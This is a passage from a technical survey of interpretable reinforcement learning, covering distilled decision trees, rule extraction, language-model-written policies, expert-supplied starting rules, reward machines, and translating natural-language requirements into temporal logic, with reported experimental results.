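
With γ = 0.99 and 1% disagreement, the general bound allows a loss of 200R. All returns lie between −100R and 100R, so any two policies satisfy it. A sharper bound uses the change in return from each disagreement. In a key-and-door grid with 16,944 states, the true gap was 0.07, in the copy's favour. The general bound allowed a gap of about 990, while the sharper one gave 0.07. But the sharper bound needs a complete model of the environment and a list of every reachable state, which few domain experts will have.

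### Training a tree directly

Distillation requires a trained network. A differentiable decision tree can learn from rewards without one. An ordinary tree is hard to train this way because its tests are all or nothing: a slight change in a threshold usually leaves every decision as it was, so the learning algorithm gets no hint about which way to move it. The differentiable version replaces each test with a sigmoid, a smooth function that runs from 0 to 1:

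p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(w·x − c)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w their weights, c a threshold and k the steepness. A share p of the decision goes down one branch and 1 − p down the other. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree's output is the average over the leaves, weighted by the share that reaches each. Because this output changes smoothly with every number in the tree, standard reinforcement learning algorithms can adjust them all. An expert can also write the starting tree, as in a system called ProLoNets.

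A tree in this state is barely more readable than a neural network, because every test mixes all the inputs and every leaf affects every decision. The algorithm therefore hardens the tree as a last step. It keeps only the input with the largest weight in each node, replaces the sigmoid with a strict threshold, and makes each leaf choose its most probable action.

Hardening can change what the policy does. Suppose a trained node in a fishery tree favours fishing when 0.8 × stock + 0.6 × (change since last year) exceeds 0.4. The hardened node drops the second term and fishes whenever the stock exceeds 0.5. If the stock is 0.6 after falling by 0.2, the trained node slightly favours not fishing, while the hardened one fishes.

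In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) measured this kind of loss in a related design. Their network has one layer of units that behave like "and" and another that behaves like "or". After training, they remove unneeded connections, round the remaining weights to −6 or 6, and read off logical rules. If the best policy involves chance, they leave the "or" layer unrounded and attach probabilities to the actions.

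In a simplified Blackjack, the trained network won 42.2% of games, the extracted program won 40.8%, and an ordinary network won 42.8%. In a taxi game, Baugh and colleagues could not get their model to learn from rewards and had to distil it from an ordinary network. After rounding, their policies failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions. In a corridor with three doors, 26 of 32 training runs succeeded, and 25 of these produced programs that reached the end in the fewest possible steps.

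Rounding caused the one failed extraction. One action depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Rounding made the weights equal, so the condition with the smallest weight could trigger the action by itself, and the program chose two actions at once.

The successful programs were easy to alter. The researchers changed the corridor so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking into it. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed in the new one, but a program with a few hand-edited rules finished in the fewest steps without retraining.

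### Searching for a program

Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL), which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches for a policy in a small programming language, guided by a neural teacher. The designer first decides what a program may contain. For a fishery, this might be one comparison, one subtraction and a constant. The search starts from a simple program, tries small changes, and keeps those that bring its actions closer to the teacher's. It could find the constant escapement rule, but never a rule that depends on last year's stock, because the language cannot express one.

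Kohler and colleagues count PIRL among the methods that worked only on small, purpose-built problems. Their own system, INTERPRETER, uses a loop like VIPER's to distil a network into a decision tree, then rewrites the tree as "if" and "else" statements in Python rather than in a custom language. Each test in the tree can use either a single input or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's.

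In these 2024 experiments, programs with at most 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, and extraction took minutes. No single program reached the teacher's level on Tennis. The programs also matched the teachers on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but could not control two others, Walker2d and Hopper.

The researchers then used the programs to correct bad behaviour. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the goal given in the manual is to rescue divers, but the score rewards killing enemies. The agent brought at least one diver to the surface in 18.6% of cases. Adding a line at the top of the program that told the agent to go up once it had a diver raised this to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height instead of the ball's. The two are almost perfectly correlated in normal play, so the fault does not show in the score,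 but it matters when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing one variable name fixed it.

These are good examples of what a readable policy makes possible. However, the people who found and fixed the faults had built the system, and in both games they already knew about the fault from earlier research. Nineteen machine learning practitioners also rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy more interpretable and trustworthy than those of three other methods. These ratings are opinions, and none of the practitioners was a domain expert in the sense used here.

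### Reading a list of rules

Garrido-Merchán's programs, published in July 2026, are ordered lists in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The agent goes down the list and obeys the first rule whose condition holds. In one task, DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in the room beyond. This is one of the extracted programs, put into words:

| Rule | Condition | Action |
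|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a path to the goal | Follow it |
| 2 | The key is directly ahead | Pick it up |
| 3 | The door is directly ahead and the agent has the key | Operate the door |
| 4 | The door is directly ahead | Operate the door |
| 5 | There is a path to the key | Follow it |
| 6 | There is a path to the door | Follow it |
| 7 | The way ahead is blocked | Turn right |
| 8 | None of the above | Operate whatever is ahead |

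At first the locked door blocks every path to the goal, so rule 1 does not apply. The agent walks to the key (rule 5), picks it up (rule 2), walks to the door (rule 6) and opens it (rule 3), after which rule 1 applies.

A careful reader can also find faults in the rules. Rule 3 is redundant because rule 4 takes the same action whenever rule 3 applies. Rule 4 looks like a mistake. An agent that faces the locked door without the key will try to open it, and because nothing changes, the rule will apply again at every step until time runs out. Such positions are presumably rare, since the typical extracted program always reached the goal on the largest grid.

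The table omits the hardest part of the task, which is finding a path. "Follow it" calls a shortest-path search that Garrido-Merchán supplied, so the extraction only had to learn when to use it. With that help, the programs did about as well as their teachers. A further stage tries small edits to the programs and keeps those that raise the return. In the smaller key-and-door grid, where the return can be computed exactly, the edited programs beat undertrained teachers in all 15 runs and reached the best possible return in 14.

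*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, July 2026) uses a different method to extract rules. Inductive logic programming looks for the shortest set of rules that accounts for a set of examples, here situations paired with the agent's actions. The user supplies the vocabulary, such as "a vehicle is in the same lane". The network still chooses the actions, so the rules explain the policy without replacing it.

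In a simulated warehouse, two agents carry shelves to a delivery point. The extracted rules accounted for only about 30% of what the agents did at the end of training, even though the rules sound sensible. Under one rule, for example, an agent carrying nothing moves forward if a wanted shelf is just to the north. This result is a measured example of the problem Rudin raises with relying on explanations. The rules for loading a shelf were more faithful than those for moving and turning, perhaps because an agent can reach the same place by many routes.

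### Policies written by language models

Language models can now write a readable policy directly, with no neural teacher. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a description, in Python, of a task's states, actions and reward, but not of how the environment responds to actions. The model wrote ten candidate policies, the researchers' program ran them all, and the model then received the results of the best one and tried again. They compared the final policy with the best of several standard reinforcement learning algorithms on 19 tasks:

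| Tasks | Number | The language model's policy compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated grid worlds | 5 | Level on all five, but neither solved two of them |
| Maze with a rolling ball | 1 | Level |
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 4 | Better on one, level on three |
| Robot bodies and joints (MuJoCo) | 6 | Worse on four, at least level on two |
| Insulin dosing, pandemic rules, motorway traffic | 3 | Better on insulin and traffic, at least level on the pandemic |

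The language model therefore matched or beat reinforcement learning on 15 of the 19 tasks, including two that neither solved. On 11 tasks it needed less than a tenth as much experience as reinforcement learning. It did worse only on tasks where the policy has to set the turning force at each joint. It did well with the robot arm, where an action moves the hand by a chosen distance, so the difficulty seems to be low-level control rather than robots in general.

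The model may have seen many of these tasks during training. In one case it reproduced a maze from public documentation, and Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced the maze with a new one. The random grid worlds are better evidence because they were new. In the two unsolved grids, the agent had to visit two special squares in the right order before going to the goal. Once the researchers told the model this, it wrote a policy that did so.

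Some of the policies are short lists of rules or simple controllers that push harder the further the system is from its target. But in the grid worlds, the program runs a planning algorithm at every step. A programmer could read and check this code but could not predict the agent's next action without running it. The experiment measured reward and the amount of experience needed, but did not have anyone read the policies.

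In November, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) went further in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* and gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the environment's full source code. The agent's policies matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning on a range of benchmarks, including team battles in the video game StarCraft, with much less experience and sometimes no trial runs. Because a real system such as a wild fishery has no source code, the approach suits experts who already trust a simulation of their system, and its policies will inherit that simulation's errors.

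### What readability costs

A readable policy does not always earn less reward than a neural one, despite the common assumption that it must. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved in 2022 that in mazes where the agent's position can vary continuously, there is always a small decision tree that acts optimally. Each test in this tree compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. Kohler and colleagues object that calling the policy a tree does not make it readable, and that such tests are equations a person has to work through. The proof also shows only that such a tree exists, not that a learning algorithm will find it.

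Limiting each test to one input can make some decisions hard to represent. Suppose the right decision depends on whether predators outnumber prey. On a chart of one against the other, the boundary between the two decisions is a diagonal line, which single-input tests can only approximate with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proves that with B intervals per input, the error on a slanted boundary shrinks no faster than 1/B, while the number of cells the boundary crosses grows as B^(d−1), where d is the number of inputs. With ten intervals per input, the boundary crosses on the order of a thousand cells for four inputs and ten million for eight. A test that combines inputs can express the same boundary in one line of code, but the reader then has to understand a sum.

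On the Atari games, Kohler and colleagues found that no decision tree with single-input tests came close to its teacher's performance, however many nodes it had. Allowing tests on the difference between two inputs closed most of the gap. On CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, Garrido-Merchán's rule lists scored nearly 80 points lower than ordinary decision trees, while the teacher scored 490. Both the lists and the trees use single-input tests, so the form of the policy matters as well as the tests.

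CartPole also shows that a policy can seem sensible to a reader and still perform badly. The shortest rule list had nine rules and amounted to the textbook advice of pushing towards the side where the pole is tipping, so somebody who knew the physics might well have approved it. The list chose the same action as the teacher in about 90% of states but scored only about 210, because small errors built up over a long episode.

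The broadest comparison is the 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues, who distilled neural networks into about 40,000 small policies. These were linear formulas, decision trees that test one input at a time, decision trees that test combinations of inputs, and very small neural networks. No type gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task. A small network did best at landing a spacecraft, and a tree did best at Pong. Only fairly simple policies won at Pong, possibly because a simple policy is less likely to copy the original network's quirks. None of the policies solved Seaquest, where the agent observes 180 numbers.

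That last result shows that matching the teacher can be a low bar, since it depends on how good the teacher was. In simulation, readable policies have ranged from outperforming unreadable ones to failing completely, and nobody can yet reliably predict where a new task will fall in that range. The best warning sign so far is the number of inputs, which in the same evaluation was by far the strongest predictor of how long a good policy took to compute an action.

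### Measuring readability without readers

Human readers could not compare 40,000 policies, so Kohler and colleagues used the two measures described earlier, computing time and program size. Rewriting every policy as plain code first, a step they call unfolding, is essential because the measures otherwise mostly reflect the software. In the 2024 INTERPRETER paper, for example, Kohler and colleagues used speed as a sign of readability. They reported 79 microseconds per action for their Python programs and 236 for trees of the same size in a standard software library, a gap that reflects the software because the library's trees are not three times harder for a person to follow.

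After unfolding, trees are quicker than networks, but a network can take fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters, so the two measures can give different rankings. This fits Lipton's point that trees are not always more readable than networks.

The researchers support their measures in two ways. The results agree with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, and networks that score well also take much less time to verify by computer. But the earlier studies concerned one-off classification, and a quick computer proof does not show that a person would find the policy easy to understand. The nine-rule CartPole list would score very well on both measures, but they describe only a single decision or the program as a whole, not what happens over an episode.

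Veronese and colleagues propose four other measures for extracted rules:

- The activation rate is the share of the agent's actions that the rules also recommend in the same situation.
- Feature coverage is the share of the conditions in the rules that mention a given feature.
- Syntactic distance measures how far two sets of rules differ in their wording.
- Semantic distance measures how far they differ in the actions they recommend.

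These measures can reveal things that the reward does not. In the warehouse, for example, the two agents' rules recommended increasingly similar actions, even though their wording stayed different. But the activation rate only counts how often the rules include the action that the agent took, with no penalty for recommending other actions as well. A useless set of rules that recommended every action in every situation would therefore score 100%.

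Like computing time and program size, these four measures cannot tell whether a condition means anything to the person who has to read it.

### Choosing the inputs

The DoorKey experiment isolates the effect of vocabulary. Garrido-Merchán trained decision trees in two versions. One used relations, such as whether the key is directly ahead and which way leads to the door. The other used the row and column of each object. All of them learned on an 8 × 8 grid and then faced other sizes without retraining. The table gives typical returns, where about 1 is the best possible:

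| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 (training) | 16 × 16 | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 12,038 parameters |
| Prolog rules, relations | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 rules |
| VIPER tree, relations | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 14 leaves |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 387 leaves |

The same algorithm produced both trees, so the inputs account for the whole difference. "Column 5 or higher" may be a useful condition on one grid and meaningless on another, and a tree without an input that describes paths has to list hundreds of such places instead. The logic program had no advantage over a tree that used the same relations. This is encouraging for domain experts because they can choose meaningful quantities, which is hard to do with an algorithm.

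Poorly chosen inputs can also make a simple policy hard to understand. Kohler and colleagues distilled an expert's rule for fertilising maize into a short Python program that reproduced all of the expert's decisions. The original rule applies doses of 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program instead subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen and compares the result with −39.5. An agricultural specialist confirmed that the program uses relevant features, but a difference between nitrogen and days has no physical meaning. The same kind of test is clear in Pong, where the difference is the distance between two objects.

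A policy can use only the inputs chosen for it. The Atari programs receive the coordinates of objects, which the researchers' software reads from the game's memory, instead of the screen image. If the inputs leave out the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, the submarine cannot learn to surface for air, and if they leave out the walls in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent cannot find its way through the maze. Reading the finished program may not reveal the gap, because a missing input leaves no trace in the code. A reader has to know the task to notice that the Seaquest policy never uses the oxygen level.

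The algorithm can instead invent its own concepts. In the corridor experiment, Baugh and colleagues trained a network to turn the agent's view into true-or-false facts for the rules to use. These facts have names like "a_5" and "a_8", so another program looks for the shortest description of each in terms of the original view. It finds, for example, that "a_8" holds when the agent cannot see the square two steps ahead. This worked with a view of nine squares. In a hospital or a fishery, experts might have no word for what an invented concept describes.

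Experts can also start with too many inputs and remove those that make no difference. Veronese and colleagues scrambled one type of fact at a time in the warehouse rules and measured how much worse the rules matched the agents. The match worsened most when they scrambled what an agent was carrying or where the wanted shelves were, and least when they scrambled the other agent's position, which suggests leaving that position out. But the test measures only how often a fact affects the match with recorded behaviour, so a fact that rarely matters, such as an approaching collision, would also look dispensable.

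## Simulation experiments on putting an expert's rules into an agent

Distillation and program search give experts a policy to read after training. Experts also know useful things before training starts, such as a rough strategy that works or an action that nobody should take. An agent without this knowledge has to learn it by trial and error, and in a long task it may never succeed. Several groups have therefore let people supply this knowledge as a decision tree, a short program or plain English. Most of their evidence comes from simulation, and only some of the experiments involved human users.

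### A decision tree as the starting policy

ProLoNets turn an expert's decision tree into a differentiable tree, which reinforcement learning can improve. *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and Gombolay, 2021) illustrates the conversion with CartPole and the rule "move left if the cart is right of centre, otherwise move right". The agent observes four numbers, and the first is the cart's position, which is 0 at the centre.

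1. The condition mentions only the position, so the node gets the weights [1, 0, 0, 0] and the threshold 0.
2. The leaf for moving left gets the values [1, 0], and the leaf for moving right gets [0, 1].
3. In the state [2, 1, 0, 3], the node computes 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88, so the agent moves left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12.

The agent therefore follows the rule closely when the cart is far from the centre and chooses almost at random when the cart is near the centre, which leaves room to explore. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts all the numbers, including the steepness of the sigmoid.

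A tree with a handful of rules may be too small for a good policy, so the algorithm can also grow the tree. It trains a second copy that has a new random test with two leaves in place of each old leaf. If the new leaves favour particular actions more strongly than the old leaf did, the algorithm adds them to the tree that the agent uses.

The hardest test was the full strategy game StarCraft II against the game's built-in opponent. One of the researchers wrote the starting rules. The table gives the share of games won:

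| Opponent | Starting rules alone | After training | All other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

Two of the other methods had access to the same rules. One imitated them before learning from reward, and the other used the tree only to lay out its network and had to learn the conditions itself. Neither won a game in 5,000 attempts, so in this test the rules helped only when they were in the policy from the start.

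Rules with some errors still worked better than random ones. In a smaller StarCraft task, the average score fell from 8.9 to 5.9 when the researchers reversed the sign of about 10% of the tree's numbers, and to 4.1 when they reversed about 15%. A tree with random numbers scored −1.3.

Silva and Gombolay also ran a study with 15 people, mostly computer science students, who spent about 45 minutes each on directing two drones to follow two simulated wildfires. They built trees from ready-made conditions, such as whether a fire lay to the west, and ready-made actions. The reward was minus the distance to the fires, so scores closer to zero are better:

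| Starting tree | Median before training | Median after training |
|---|---|---|
| Built by a participant | −23 | −7.9 |
| Random | −87 | −52 |

The participants' trees performed better before training than the random trees did after it. This is good evidence that people new to a task can supply a useful starting policy in one sitting, at least if they are used to if-then logic and somebody else has chosen the conditions. The study measured how well the drones flew but did not test whether the participants could still follow what their agent was doing after training.

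### What training does to the expert's rules

Nobody measured whether a ProLoNet stays readable after refinement in these experiments, and it may not, because the zeros in [1, 0, 0, 0] are only starting values. Suppose training changes the weights to [0.4, 0.3, 1.2, 0.9], where the last two inputs are the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. The node now combines all four inputs, so the expert can no longer read it as a statement about the cart's position alone.

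Hardening the tree would make it readable again, but it would not restore the expert's rules. The angle now has the largest weight, so the hardened test would use only the angle and drop the expert's condition. Any branches added as the tree grew were not written by a person. The expert therefore has to read the finished tree without assuming it matches the original rules, and someone has to test it again.

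Training can overwrite rules that only set the agent's starting policy. This matters much more when the expert meant a rule as a limit than when it was only a hint. An expert who wants the agent to keep obeying a rule needs a restriction on the agent's actions, such as a shield.

### Describing any part of the task

RLang, a language that Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023) present in *RLang*, lets a user make statements about every part of an MDP. Here is a short program for the two-level fishery, with low stock recorded as 0 and high stock as 1:

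```
Factor stock := S[0]
Proposition low_stock := stock < 0.5
Effect main:
    if low_stock and A == fish:
        stock' -> stock
        Reward 3
ActionRestriction protect_stock:
    if low_stock:
        Restrict fish
Policy main:
    if low_stock:
        Execute wait
    else:
        Execute fish
```

S stands for the current state, A for the action, and a prime marks a value at the next step. Each declaration corresponds to part of the MDP:

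| Declaration | Part of the MDP | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | State | The first number in the state is the stock |
| Proposition | A set of states | A stock below 0.5 counts as low |
| Effect | Transitions and reward | Fishing a low stock keeps it low and yields 3 |
| ActionRestriction | Available actions | No fishing at low stock |
| Policy | Policy | Wait at low stock, otherwise fish |

The program does not describe the effects of fishing a high stock or of waiting. RLang allows such gaps. When a learning algorithm queries a missing case, RLang returns "unknown", and the algorithm has to learn that case from experience.

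The language also does not specify how an algorithm should use each statement. In one demonstration, a Q-learning agent calculated its initial Q-table from the stated effects and rewards. In another, an agent learning to land a spacecraft followed the user's policy part of the time, and less often as its own policy improved. Both learned faster than agents without the program.

Simple or inexact statements were often enough. In one grid world with lava pits, moves failed a third of the time. The program described the moves as if they always worked, yet the informed agent reached high returns early in training. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A policy of a few lines, which pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, averaged −119 without any learning. The usual standard for solving the task is −110.

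Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues wrote all the programs themselves and tested no users. They intend RLang for people who cannot write learning algorithms, but its users still have to know that the stock is S[0], or have a programmer set up names for such variables. An RLang declaration can refer only to the current state, the action and the next state, so "measure after sampling" can be expressed only if the state records whether a sample is aboard, whereas a reward machine keeps that record itself.

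### Generalising rules from a trained agent

Domain knowledge can also improve an agent after training. A method called LEGIBLE mines rules from the agent and generalises them with domain knowledge. Suppose the mined rules show that a CartPole agent pushes right when the pole leans far to the right, but include no matching rule for the left. Someone who knows that the task is symmetrical can reflect the first rule to get the missing one.

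A simulation can test an expert's new rule by forcing the agent to obey it. If the agent earned a higher reward, the rule would describe something the agent had not learned. Writing a rule such as "left and right are equivalent" is easier for an expert than writing a policy, because the rule states a fact about the task and the expert doesn't have to decide what the agent should do.

### From free text to a decision tree

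Many experts would rather write their rules as a paragraph than as a program. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to turn such paragraphs into decision trees, which then served as starting policies, as in ProLoNets.

Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied the training data. Each worker filled in a tree with up to 15 boxes, choosing from a fixed list of conditions and actions for a taxi driver or a car on a motorway, and then described the tree in English. This produced 400 pairs of trees and descriptions. The network reproduced the tree exactly for 86.3% of the taxi descriptions and 80.4% of the motorway ones.

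A typical error was an unnecessary condition. One description called for driving to the city, but the network produced a tree that checked the waiting time first. Such a tree looks plausible, so a user would need to compare it with the original text to notice the mistake. The system shows the tree before training starts, so the user has a chance to make this comparison.

The accuracy figures are probably too high. The workers wrote their descriptions after building the trees, so the text tends to follow the tree's structure, as Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also added reworded copies of the descriptions before splitting the data into training and test sets, so versions of the same description could end up in both.

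Starting from text gave only a small advantage in reward. The table compares the best scores during training, using the five best of 10 to 15 trees derived from text:

| Starting policy | Taxi | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Tree from text | 8.79 | 10.00 |
| Random tree | 8.26 | 9.81 |
| Ordinary neural network | 8.22 | −0.36 |

On the motorway, the scores of the two kinds of tree differ by less than the standard error of either. Most of the benefit there came from using a tree of either kind.

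The only human participants were the crowd workers, who only supplied data. They saw pictures of the two tasks but never watched an agent carry out their instructions. The work therefore provides no evidence on whether users understand the resulting policies or find writing text easier than building a tree directly.

### Reward machines written by language models

The 2021 network could choose only from a list of about 20 conditions and actions per task. General-purpose language models can now write the vocabulary as well as the specification. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, October 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description and a picture of a task. The model wrote a reward machine, Python code for the labelling function, and an English instruction for each state. A second language model criticised the draft, the first revised it, and a person could optionally check the result.

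The agent receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction along with its observations. Instructions with similar meanings have similar encodings, so what the agent learns about picking up a red key can help it pick up a blue one. In one demonstration, an agent completed a new task made of familiar steps without further training.

With these machines, agents solved three long grid-world tasks involving keys and doors, while the other methods made no progress on them. They also learned to mine a diamond in a game like Minecraft, which requires gathering wood, stone and iron first. But the ordinary learning agents in these comparisons received a reward only at the end. The results show that dividing a task into stages helps, but not that the stages were the ones an expert would have chosen.

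Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured correctness by having several smaller, openly available language models write specifications for 1,000 grid-world tasks and having another language model judge them. Larger models made fewer mistakes. Mistral-Small was better at writing the machine than the labelling code, so a user who checked only the machine would have missed many of the model's errors.

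In a later, stricter test, *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) compared generated reward machines with ones written by experts. The open model Gemma 4 generated ten machines for each of 12 tasks, such as collecting coloured objects in a given order while avoiding triangles. It had to invent its own propositions first. Two machines counted as equivalent if the same shortest sequences of labels, up to 15 steps long, completed the task. Of the 120 generated machines, 114 were equivalent to the expert's.

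The six failures were malformed machines, for example ones with two possible next states for the same label. Software can detect this kind of error. None of the 120 was a well-formed machine for the wrong task, which would be much harder to detect.

This success depended on the researchers asking for a separate machine for each subtask and combining the results with a program. Given the propositions, this approach produced the right machine every time. When the researchers asked for one machine for the whole task, all 30 attempts failed on three robot tasks whose steps can happen in more than one order. The task descriptions were also short and precise, so the results may not carry over to goals described by a biologist or a doctor.

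### When the labels are wrong

Labelling code reads simulator data, which a real robot doesn't have. Parac and colleagues therefore used Gemma 4 to decide from camera images which propositions were true. In a simple grid world, 99.6% of its labels were correct. In a simulated robot scene, it was right only 59% of the time about whether a window was fully open. Always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time, because the window was fully open in 36% of the images.

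Since one false label can push a reward machine into the wrong state for good, Parac and colleagues let the agent keep a probability for each state. Suppose a rover really collects a sample on 2% of steps, and its detector reports 95% of real samples but also gives a false report on 1% of the other steps. A report then indicates a real sample with probability

0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.66

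The agent therefore records a 66% chance that a sample is aboard. The method also uses facts about the environment. For example, a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of an open drawer has no effect while the drawer is locked.

The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task:

| Task | Labels taken as correct | Probabilities over machine states | Perfect labels |
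|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put a cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put a cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The probabilities make up for most labelling errors, but not all. Closing and locking requires the agent to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which the vision model recognised least accurately. The method also requires the detector's error rate for each proposition, so somebody has to label a set of examples correctly first.

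The reward machine greatly improved the agent's success rate, even with imperfect labels. The trained agent succeeded in 14% of episodes when the vision model judged from images whether an agent had visited three triangles in the right order, but in every episode when the model only labelled individual facts and the machine tracked the order.

All of these policies used propositions and reward machines written by experts, not the generated ones. Each half of the method works well on these tasks, but the experiments did not test the full process from an English sentence to a trained agent, and no users took part.

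### Asking about vague and ambiguous requirements

Real requirements are often incomplete. For example, "Keep the stock high for a while" has neither a threshold nor a time window, and signal temporal logic needs both. A language model that translates it directly has to make up the numbers.

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first asks the user to clarify a requirement. It looks for missing times, numbers and logical connections, asks about each one and rewrites the requirement with the answer. Then it looks for ambiguous wording, such as an "it" that could refer to either of two signals. To find the source of an ambiguity, it generates several formulas from the same sentence, translates them back into English and compares the results.

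The researchers tested the system on two existing collections of English requirements paired with formulas. Ten people answered its questions, all with at least three years of experience in STL. The table compares the system with the best earlier method, which asks no questions:

| Measure | Earlier method | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching symbols, first collection | 52.8% | 67.1% |
| Matching symbols, second collection | 57.2% | 70.7% |
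| Agreement on test signals, first collection | 70.3% | 82.7% |
| Agreement on test signals, second collection | 73.6% | 84.9% |

The first measure compares formulas symbol by symbol, so its scores aren't comparable with the exact-match figures for decision trees. A formula with one wrong threshold scores well even though it defines a different requirement, and a correct formula written in another way can score lower. The second measure is more informative because it checks whether the two formulas accept and reject the same signals.

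People without training in STL might benefit most from such questions, because they often overlook the problems. Three computer science students with only basic instruction correctly classified 79% of requirements as vague or complete and 72% as ambiguous or clear. The system's detectors were correct on 91% and 93%. But the researchers created most of these defects by using GPT-4o to alter clear requirements, and they trained the detectors on similar alterations. Requirements from a hospital or a fishery may be unclear in other ways.

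An example in the paper shows why somebody still has to check the final formula. The user wants a signal x₂ to decrease for 30 seconds if another signal, x₁, exceeds 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds. In reply to the system's questions, the user explains that the decrease is 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The system then produces this formula:

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

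The formula matches neither answer. It requires x₂ to be below 0.5, not to decrease by 0.5, and its 30 seconds start at time zero. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ during a period that ended 70 seconds earlier. The questions were sensible and the user answered them, but the error arose when the answers were translated into the formula.

Fang and colleagues did not train an agent on any of the formulas. Their participants answered questions about requirements taken from a collection, rather than explaining goals of their own.

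### A success rate chosen by the user

A user may accept some errors in translation but want to know how many to expect. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, let the user choose a success rate, such as 99%, and design the translation to reach it. Their system builds an LTL formula one piece at a time:

1. It asks a language model many times for the next operator or proposition and counts how often each answer appears.
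2. It keeps every answer above a cutoff. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets this cutoff using sample translations whose correct answers are known, so that the kept answers include the right one as often as the user requires.
3. If only one answer remains, the system adds it to the formula.
4. If several remain, a second language model goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps only the answers that both models support.
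5. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

For example, the first model might output "eventually" 70% of the time, "always" 25% and "until" 5%. With a cutoff of 20%, the first two remain. If the second model keeps only "eventually", the system continues without asking the user for help. Adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%.

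The guarantee is an average over instructions drawn from the same source as the samples, so it does not give a 99% chance for any particular formula. It no longer holds if a new user describes tasks very differently, although the method still performed well when this was tested. A laboratory would need to collect and translate a set of its own instructions before relying on the 99% figure.

The guarantee also assumes that the user can recognise the right answer and will stop the translation if it is missing. Someone who knows LTL can do this, but a domain expert who has to choose between "eventually" and "always eventually" may guess, and the guarantee would be calculated as if that guess were correct.

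### Asking about concrete cases

An expert can avoid reading the logic by judging an example. If two formulas differ in meaning, some sequence of events satisfies one but violates the other, and software can search for it. The expert then only has to decide whether that sequence is acceptable.

The rover's task had two plausible formulas, which differed on whether the rover may run its instrument before it has a sample. The path from the bench to the sampling site and back satisfies the first formula but violates the second. A chemist can look at this path and decide whether a blank reading is acceptable without reading either formula. With eight candidate formulas, three well-chosen examples can be enough to narrow them to one.

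This kind of question seems well suited to domain experts because it requires only knowledge they already have. But the expert's answers can only select among the candidates the language model produced. If every candidate omits the rule about the hazard zone, the candidates do not differ on it, so the search will not generate a question about it.

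## Simulation experiments on letting the user choose among policies

An expert who cannot write a rule in advance may still recognise a good policy when they see one. Several groups have therefore designed algorithms that produce more than one acceptable policy or action and leave the final choice to the user. They have tested these algorithms mostly on simulated tasks and patient records, usually without a real user.

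### Why many policies score about equally

Very different models can fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a Rashomon set as a collection of models trained on the same data whose errors differ by no more than a chosen margin.

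In reinforcement learning, near-ties often arise because the reward measures so few outcomes. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, point out that medical applications often use survival as the only reward. If two doses of a drug keep equally many patients alive but one causes worse side effects, a doctor can still tell which is better, even though the reward is the same for both.

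The choice of action also matters more in some states than in others. In the two-level fishery, fishing a low stock for one year reduces value by less than 4% of the best achievable. A manager with a reason that the model leaves out, such as keeping a processing plant open, could sensibly do this once but not every year, and this difference is the main difficulty in offering people a choice of actions.

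### Choosing among actions

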